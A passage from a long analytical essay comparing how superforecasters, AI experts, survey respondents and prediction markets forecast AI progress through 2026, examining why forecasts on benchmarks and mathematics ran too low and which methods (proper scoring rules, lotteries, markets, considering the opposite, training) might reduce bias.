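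Four of the resolved questions were about what AI could do. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages), and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
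| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the benchmark figures are the forecast probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. The superforecasters' figures were far below 50% on all three benchmarks. The experts' figures were far below 50% on MATH and MMLU but fairly close to it on QuALITY.

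The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, but that would be right only if the questions were independent. The same improvement in language models contributed to all four outcomes, so together they provide little more evidence than one would.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and only 32 of the experts specialized in AI. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement take the prospect of powerful AI seriously. The experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, because they already expected a lot from it, or both.

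The climate questions help here. Both groups expected too much of green technology:

- Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50.
- Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. They captured 0.01 million.

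General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain why the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts' errors smaller on AI but larger on climate, as we would expect if specialists tended to be optimistic about their own field regardless of the facts. Two climate questions and four AI questions are too few to settle the matter.

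Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, which were assuming that nothing would change and extrapolating trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

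This humbling result isn't specific to AI. The institute points out that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. By contrast, assuming no change would have produced terrible forecasts of MATH scores in 2022.

### Four months of argument

The organizers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views on the long-run dangers. People who were most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when an outcome was unlikely to embarrass them.

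If that is right, loyalty to a side distorts forecasts most when nobody can score them. Tournament results would then understate how much loyalty matters in public debate, where claims about the distant future are common. But the same pattern would appear if worried participants sincerely believed that AI would become dangerous only later.

Discussion did seem to make forecasts worse on at least one shorter-range question. Experts and superforecasters both ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. According to a reader's comment on the Planned Obsolescence post, the experts lowered their forecasts a lot after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Companies were already spending $100 million on training runs well before 2030, so the forecasts can come true only if spending stalls or falls.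 The experts may have deferred to people with better forecasting records, which would be sensible on most questions.

### The AI Digest survey

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 were very different from the superforecasters. The organizers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter. Most had some AI experience, usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting figures in the table include the late update after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

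| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 72% | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
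| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and the other three included both overestimates and underestimates. The RE-Bench outcome comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. The revenue forecast started from an out-of-date figure, as discussed earlier, but was still about half the actual revenue.

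The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, mainly because of the weapons forecast. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. The ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as on capability, so they are a less direct test than a benchmark.

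The half of the respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the more cautious half. The cautious half's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Accurate forecasts for one year of benchmarks therefore don't show which half is right about 2030. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think those scores are little evidence of whether AI can do the rest of what it would need to do.

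### LEAP in 2025 and 2026

The LEAP panel, described earlier, gives the best view of what a broad range of informed people have recently expected. It has run almost monthly since summer 2025.

The clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

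A reader's comment on the institute's report makes this look less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already solve. With 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The reader is right that the test is noisy, but the panelists were forecasting the published score and could see how small the set was. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems, which would make the forecasts look even worse.

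Forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best system had reached 40% before the year began. Todd expected 97% in 2030, and the best score was already close to that by September 2026.

The third test was METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about it between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the published record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

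Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The forecast was not absurd, but within three weeks one new model accounted for nearly all the growth expected for the year. Todd had forecast six hours, which still seemed on track in October. If Todd's forecast proves right, the median expert's forecast will have been a little over half the actual figure.

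LEAP panelists did raise their estimates of AI's importance, on average. In the first survey and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be to society by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

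Superforecasters had been the more skeptical group, and they moved further toward expecting a large effect. Someone who doubts AI because others are excited about it would have had little reason to make that change in a year when excitement was growing. On some questions, superforecasters had become more bullish than experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. But 74% of panelists stayed within one point of their first answer. The scale measures AI's effect on society, so the revision shows that opinions changed, but not that they became more accurate.

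### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054.

It happened in 2026, with the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results described earlier. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) write that people will probably remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the leading systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems.

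A strict grader could object that people guided some of this work, and that the researchers had forecast AI solving a problem rather than helping to solve one. Accepting that objection might change the date on which the forecast failed, but a forecast of 2054 would still be wrong, given the unit distance result and the hundreds of results that followed it.

LEAP's experts did better than this, partly because their question allowed for human help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This has since happened, but the forecast implied only roughly a 7% chance that it would happen by September 2026, assuming the same chance every year (about 6% a year over 15 years). Todd's forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 was similar.

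Hardly anyone had a commercial or social reason to put the date as late as 2054, since the researchers worked in AI and would, if anything, have gained from sounding optimistic. There was also no trend to extrapolate, because a famous problem is either open or solved. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath were the best available indicator, but Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

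### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared all of these groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

The evidence supports the claim that forecasts were "too slow" better than it supports Todd's ranking of the groups. The groups answered different questions. Leaders made public statements, often vague, while panelists gave numbers under fixed rules. Todd finds that things leaders promised in six months took six to 18, so some took three times as long as promised, which isn't obviously a small error. The largest error in the comparison, the date of 2054, came from AI researchers, whom Todd ranks above superforecasters. By spring 2026, superforecasters and experts gave almost the same forecasts for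 time horizons.

Todd also chose what to compare. FrontierMath, competitive programming, time horizons and open problems all come from areas where researchers can check answers automatically or almost automatically, and where AI has improved fastest. Including household robots or driverless taxis would have made the people who forecast slow progress look more accurate. The conclusion also suits Todd's reputation for taking AGI by 2030 seriously, although someone mainly concerned with reputation would probably not have published so many of their own wrong forecasts.

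By Todd's own count, about three of the rough projections made in early 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow. Of the formal forecasts that could be scored, three fell within the stated range and the other two were much too slow. Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, by contrast, was $225 billion, which may prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

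### Which kinds of forecast were too low

The studies disagree about who forecasts best, but the errors look more consistent once we sort them by what people were forecasting.

| What people forecast | Main evidence | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in language, programming and mathematics | Steinhardt, Metaculus, the 2022 tournament, LEAP | Too low |
| The same, among enthusiasts | AI Digest | Mixed, often close |
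| Famous open problems | AI Impacts, LEAP, Todd | Much too low |
| Games and robotics | The 2016 survey | Too fast |
| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest, LEAP | Too low |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | LEAP | Somewhat too low |
| Computing power and numbers of papers | Metaculus | Too high |
| GDP and employment | Todd and most other forecasters | About right so far |
| Public concern about technology | AI Digest | Too high |

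Respondents to the AI Digest's survey overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology and underestimated how much revenue AI companies would earn. Neither hype nor contrarianism alone would produce this pattern. Contrarians should have given low forecasts for public concern and computing power too, and people carried away by excitement should have given high forecasts for benchmarks and revenue.

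Some rows rest on very little evidence. The public concern row is based on a single question, and several respondents may have typed 1% or 2% without much thought. GDP and employment seldom change much over a year or two, so it was easy to forecast that they would barely change. The same forecast for 2030 would be far riskier.

Revenue is hard to classify as either a measure of what AI can do or a measure of what it changes. It depends on how many people pay for AI, so it could lag behind capability, as driverless taxis did, but an office worker can start using a chatbot immediately, without new machines or permits. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. That may be true of public concern, but many forecasters did extrapolate from past revenue growth. Their forecasts were too low mainly because revenue then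 grew much faster than they assumed.

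## What forecasters wrote about their reasons

A low forecast looks the same whether the forecaster distrusted the excitement about AI or misread a trend. Several of the tournaments and surveys asked participants to explain their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so hindsight didn't affect their explanations.

### What teams argued in 2022

Teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament summarized their discussions, and the organizers gave prizes for good summaries. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, collected their arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. The most common argument for late dates was that bigger versions of existing systems wouldn't be enough. Seven of the nine teams she quotes mentioned a possible need for new breakthroughs.

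Five of the nine teams mentioned that past predictions about AI had been too optimistic. Two of them used Kurzweil as their example, and a third recommended giving little weight to Yudkowsky because of his record. Another team argued that Kurzweil's early dates deserved respect because he had thought about the subject for a long time.

Giving less weight to people with a poor record is sensible and is different from contrarianism. If enthusiasts would announce an early date regardless of the evidence, their announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change a forecast. Suppose someone thinks, from the evidence, that an advance has a 20% chance of happening. After hearing from an unreliable enthusiast, a reasonable person stays at 20%, while a contrarian drops to 15%. The team summaries don't include the forecast each person would have made without hearing from enthusiasts, so readers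 can't tell whether forecasters ignored the enthusiasts or reacted against them.

One superforecaster who took part did blame distrust of hype. He wrote afterward that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also noticed hardly anyone with real expertise in machine learning. The person he came closest to persuading hadn't understood how an AI could understand cause and effect, and reading about the subject helped. That was a gap in knowledge, which is easier to fix than distrust. Another participant, who like him had strong views, made the opposite complaint, that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of it.

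Hadshar's material is also limited because it comes from questions about distant events, such as whether AGI will exist by 2100, and not from the benchmark questions that forecasters got wrong.

### High and low forecasts on the LEAP panel

Participants in LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, over 600,000 of them by experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares what experts with high and low forecasts wrote about each question.

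| Question | Reasons for high forecasts | Reasons for low forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath scores | Recent gains, new reasoning models | Fastest gains are over, current designs are limited |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | Google DeepMind's head said it was close, Olympiad gold | One problem solved in 25 years, new ideas needed |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Steady gains from scale, AI improving AI | Too little data, computing power and energy |
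| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips | Waymo more than doubling every year | Past overpromising, each city needs its own adjustments |

Most of the reasons for low forecasts concern the technology or its history, and some contain ordinary mistakes. The best FrontierMath score was 19% when the survey went out, and people with low forecasts commonly thought progress had reached the flat end of its S-shaped curve. But an S-shaped curve that ends at 100% is steepest at 50%, so a score of 19% suggests flattening only if something will stop AI far short of 100%, which some of them did believe. One expert with a high forecast read the curve correctly and expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%.

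Distrust of promoters is most visible in the answers about the Millennium Prize problems. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. It turned out to be Navier–Stokes. High forecasters treated his remark as solid evidence. Low forecasters mostly didn't mention it, and one dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests." Hassabis did have an interest, but he also knew about work that outsiders hadn't seen. People and AI solved a version of the problem in September 2026, about two months later than he had suggested, so his remark deserved more weight than the low forecasters gave it.

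Some of the low forecasts had little to do with AI. The prize's rules require at least two years between publication and award, and many forecasters who gave low numbers thought this almost ruled out 2027 and 2030. They also tended to read "substantially assist" strictly, as the question required a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude might not meet that condition, since AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that a human-only proof of a more general version appeared on the same day.

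A few experts sounded annoyed. One called Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code a "fantastic dud", another complained about Musk's promises on self-driving cars, and a third described the rapid scenario as "unhinged". Their irritation is consistent with reactance, but the first two were pointing to predictions that had failed, at least if Amodei's is applied to code in general. Others who disagreed with company leaders made a calmer economic argument, that when AI speeds up part of a job, the parts it can't do still limit how fast the whole job gets done.

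The LEAP panel's forecasts don't show that employees of AI companies predicted faster progress than economists, as we would expect if people shaded their forecasts to suit their profession. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the comparisons could miss moderate differences. LEAP also pays forecasters for accuracy, and an employee might give more optimistic forecasts when speaking at a conference.

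### The AI Digest survey

Only a few dozen of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey explained their forecasts. Epoch AI used these explanations to work out why the median forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low, and found two likely reasons. Some respondents based their forecasts on the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend, and didn't explain how they got a specific number from that. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because an AI that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

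The second reason respondents gave for low forecasts was that companies would hide how capable their systems were. This is nearly the reverse of distrusting hype. These respondents could have had a very high opinion of AI and still given a low forecast, because the question depended on published scores.

Some forecasters gave good reasons for forecasts that turned out wrong. People who overestimated SWE-bench Verified argued that companies were training their systems for it and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI's analysis found these arguments broadly right and the result slightly puzzling. On RE-Bench, the machine learning test, people with low forecasts gave little explanation beyond remarks such as "this was a naive guess." Some people with high forecasts predicted scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum, apparently without checking whether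 the test had a maximum score.

As the previous section reported, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100.

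This is evidence against the idea that one camp judges AI accurately while loyalty biases the other. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the two camps have opposite biases, which would show up only in each group's signed errors. The survey also included few real skeptics, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

The results of some well-known enthusiasts are a little more informative. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their worst benchmark forecasts overestimated the speed of progress, as you would expect from a bullish bias. But they did especially well at forecasting public concern about technology, which rose less than most respondents expected. Staff who performed badly may have kept their names private, so these ranks probably overstate how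 well the group did.

People can also be overconfident without leaning toward hype or contrarianism. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complained that confident people make claims nobody can refute, whether they say that AI can "never reason" or that it will be as smart as people with PhDs. That year he published a quiz of about 30 questions on the future of AI. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini offers to email people every January until 2030 to show how they are doing.

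A calibrated person should miss one or two of about 15 such ranges. If the questions were independent, the chance of missing five or more would be only about 1%, so five misses would be good evidence that the ranges were too narrow. But misses on AI questions tend to occur together, so many misses in one year are weaker evidence than that figure implies. The test is useful here because both skeptics and enthusiasts can fail it, and a failure need not be caused by hype or contrarianism.

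### When superforecasters predicted their own replacement

Superforecasters had a personal stake in one LEAP question, which was about when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench. This benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

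The institute's summary called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on this question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many who gave early dates had also written that an AI win wouldn't mean much. Their reasons were that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, that many questions were about weather, sports or financial data, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually win by luck. The institute's full report included these doubts, but its blog post mentioned only that people disagreed about the milestone's significance.

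Superforecasters gave the earliest date of any group for AI to pass the benchmark, but they doubted that it measured their skill. If they had been protecting their reputation, they should have given the latest date. Playing down the test in advance would also protect a reputation, but their objections were reasonable and came before any system had passed.

Even 2028 was later than the trend suggested. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an October 2025 extrapolation that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though not clearly better. The superforecasters had forecast when AI would surpass them, so their date could still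 prove right.

The same argument recurred when Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. A comparison with current human forecasts avoids part of this objection. Wilson (2026) made such a comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and found Metaculus's professional forecasters ahead of the best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

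Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he doubted the models could produce new insights until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He says he also overestimated how much forecasting depends on judgment rather than research. By his account, both were ordinary misjudgments. He now works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him a reason to be impressed, but readers can check the evidence he cites.

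### Which explanations the reasons can test

People don't always know why they chose a number. The estate agents described earlier denied that the asking price had influenced them, although it had. Forecasters' answers to related questions can also conflict. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive within 50 years. Their arguments can't have fully determined their numbers if a change of wording moved the numbers this much.

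With that caution, the table compares five explanations for forecasts that were too low.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence | Can written reasons test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on base rates | Low forecasts for anything rare, exciting or not | Common in low Millennium Prize forecasts | Mostly |
| Little knowledge of AI | Vague reasons, smaller errors among specialists | Mixed, since AI researchers also badly underestimated progress in mathematics | Partly |
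| Status quo habit | Forecasts close to the latest figure in every field | Weak, since the 2022 forecasts for green technology were too high | Partly |
| Reactance | Lower forecasts after louder promotion, with the same evidence | A few scornful remarks | No |
| Fear of seeming gullible | Lower forecasts in public than in private | No direct test | No |

The remark that AI predictions have always been too optimistic fits at least three of these. It cites a base rate, gives an irritated person a respectable reason to write down, and protects the writer from looking naive. Forecasters' later behavior reveals more about their reasons. Someone who sincerely relies on base rates should also use them for other technologies, and should raise the estimate when the record changes. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel did raise their estimates of AI's importance, as described earlier, although reactance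 could still have made the increase smaller than it should have been.

Fear of seeming gullible is the hardest reason to detect, because people who feel it have good reason to write down a different one. LEAP offers some indirect evidence. It quotes its experts anonymously and rewards them for accuracy, so they have less to fear from looking foolish, yet their forecasts for programming and mathematics were still much too low. Ordinary misjudgment was probably enough to produce those errors. Columnists and conference speakers, who sign their forecasts and seldom have them scored, may have been influenced by both misjudgment and fear.

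## Methods that reduce the pull of reputation and audience

When an audience rewards forecasters for shading their estimates, one remedy is to reward honesty more. A proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score does this, as mentioned earlier. If a forecaster believes that the chance is p but announces q, averaging the squared gap over the two possible outcomes gives an expected score of

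p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p.

This holds only if the forecaster cares only about the score. Suppose a tournament fines forecasters $100 times their Brier score, and one forecaster writes a skeptical newsletter that earns an extra 10 cents for every percentage point cut from a forecast. The most profitable choice is to cut 5 points, which earns 50 cents and adds 25 cents to the expected fine. If each point earns $1, it pays to cut as many as 50. Founders raising billions of dollars have far more to gain from shading their forecasts than any tournament could take away.

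A prize for first place also undoes the rule, as the contest model described earlier predicts. Suppose ten people believe that an AI system has a 30% chance of passing a test, and nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 30%, all ten tie and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If the tenth says 29%, that person wins outright whenever the system fails, which is 70% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues designed a lottery that restores forecasters' incentive to be honest. With ten forecasters, each starts with a 10% chance of winning. The organizer then raises that chance if the person's Brier score is better than the others' average, or lowers it if the score is worse, by a tenth of the difference.

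| What the tenth person says | Expected Brier score | Chance of a first-place prize | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.21 | 10% | 10% |
| 29% | 0.2101 | 70% | Just under 10% |
| 0% | 0.30 | 70% | 9.1% |

The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins unless there are many questions.

A forecast can't be scored if nobody can settle whether it came true. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The prediction doesn't define "reliable". Public forecasters can avoid this problem without joining a tournament. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. The forecaster reviewed all ten in August. If those probabilities are calibrated,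 AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

Outsiders can also score forecasters' records. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and grade tens of thousands of predictions. It ranks people by the Wilson score, which gives less credit for a high success rate if it comes from only a few predictions. With the usual settings, someone who is right 10 times out of 10 scores 72%, lower than the 83% for someone who is right 90 times out of 100. Like the Brier score, the Wilson score doesn't adjust for how hard the questions were. Tabarrok, who was ranked first among individuals at the time, also warns that some of the "predictions" seem to be remarks about current events.

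### Bets and prediction markets

A public bet makes forecasters pay for being wrong, and the odds can show how confident they are, as in Brundage's ten-to-one bet against Marcus. But most stakes are small compared with what a commentator can earn from their reputation, and the loss may be years away. At a 5% annual return, losing $1,000 in ten years costs $614 in today's money, while the publicity from announcing the bet comes immediately. People can also fake bets. In June 2026, Techdirt's *prediction markets* page carried a report that the betting site Polymarket had advertised through influencers who posted fake wins.

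In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. If hype pushes the price up to 60 cents, a trader who knows that is too high can profit by selling, without needing anyone's approval.

Real money may matter less to the accuracy of prediction markets than their defenders claim. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls an experiment from more than 20 years ago in which a real-money market and a play-money market were about equally accurate in predicting 208 American football games. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) found that when traders won one bet, largely by luck, and put the winnings into other markets, the extra money didn't make those markets more accurate in the short run. The prospect of a bigger market might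 still encourage people to do better research.

Prediction markets are less useful for distant questions about AI. At 5% interest, a trader who is certain that AI will reach a milestone in four years shouldn't pay more than 82 cents for a contract that pays $1 then, unless the platform pays interest, so a price of 82 cents might reflect near-certainty. Most trading is also on other subjects. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that sports make up about 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, crypto prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket.

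Traders also have to agree on what happened. *The limits of prediction markets* (Lockwood, 2026) describes $55 million of bets on Polymarket about Time magazine's Person of the Year for 2025. Users could bet on "AI" or on individuals such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, but Time chose the "Architects of AI", which caused a dispute over which bets should pay. A market on whether AI has reached "human level" could easily cause a similar dispute.

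Anonymity doesn't stop traders from copying each other, either. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined 2,500 markets and concluded that they encourage herding, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* Asking people for probabilities can work as well as trading. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference in accuracy between markets and teams that stated probabilities. With both methods, small groups of proven forecasters were more accurate than larger crowds.

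### A million forecasts

In the largest test of forecasting crowds, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus on questions covering 12 fields over ten years. The study appeared in PNAS in October 2026 and had earlier been released as *The knowability of the future*. It found that the forecasts were very well calibrated overall, a result that did not surprise Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

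According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the crowds were biased in some fields, overestimating the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimating the probability of events involving elections. The forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and later became more accurate mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, also found that the calibration of prediction markets varies by field.

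The bias on technology can be consistent with the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, because technology includes much more than AI capability. A crowd could expect too many product launches while underestimating benchmark scores. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto scored made errors in both directions. Good calibration across a million forecasts is also very weak evidence that a small group of them is well calibrated. If 1,000 were about AI capability and all were 20 points too low, the average of the whole set would change by only 0.02 points.

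### Accountability and considering the opposite

Rewards for honesty can't help people who sincerely believe a one-sided reading of the evidence, so psychologists have also tried to change how people reason. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgment improves it only under certain conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has views they don't know. People who know the audience's views tend to move toward them, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

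Well-known AI commentators rarely meet these conditions, because they know what their subscribers think and have years of published opinions to defend. An editor could help by asking a writer for a forecast before saying who will question it. This may not be enough, though, because Taber and Lodge told their students that they would have to explain the controversy to others, and the students still favored their own side.

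Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help. Other students had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this largely removed the bias. A forecaster can likewise ask whether a flaw in a benchmark would seem as serious if the AI system had failed the test.

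Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after suggesting a high or low price. The suggestion had less than half as much effect on experts who were first asked to think of reasons why it might be wrong. However, asking for too many reasons can backfire. In a study of hindsight by Sanna and colleagues (2002), thinking of two ways that events could have turned out differently made people less sure that the actual outcome had been inevitable. Trying to think of ten made them more sure, probably because they struggled to come up with that many.

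The method is also limited by what people know. A skeptic who has never heard of a new training technique can't think of it as a reason to expect faster progress.

### Training and teams

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began in 2011. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or none, and to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy, and grouping the most accurate forecasters into elite teams improved it further.

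Chang and colleagues (2016) analyzed four years of the project and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with no training. The training taught people, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened.

An improvement of 11% is impressive for an hour's work but small compared with forecasters' errors on AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the actual MATH result a 9.3% chance. If this is scored as a yes-or-no question, their Brier score is 0.82. An 11% reduction in that score would be equivalent to raising the forecast to about 14%.

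Training may also do little to correct the errors on AI benchmarks, because those were mostly in one direction. Satopää and colleagues (2021) separated forecasters' errors into bias, which pushes forecasts in one direction, and noise, which scatters them at random. They found that training, teamwork and selecting talented people all worked largely by reducing noise. Starting from past frequencies may even have made the benchmark errors worse, because nothing like the recent progress had happened before.

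### Anonymous panels and medians

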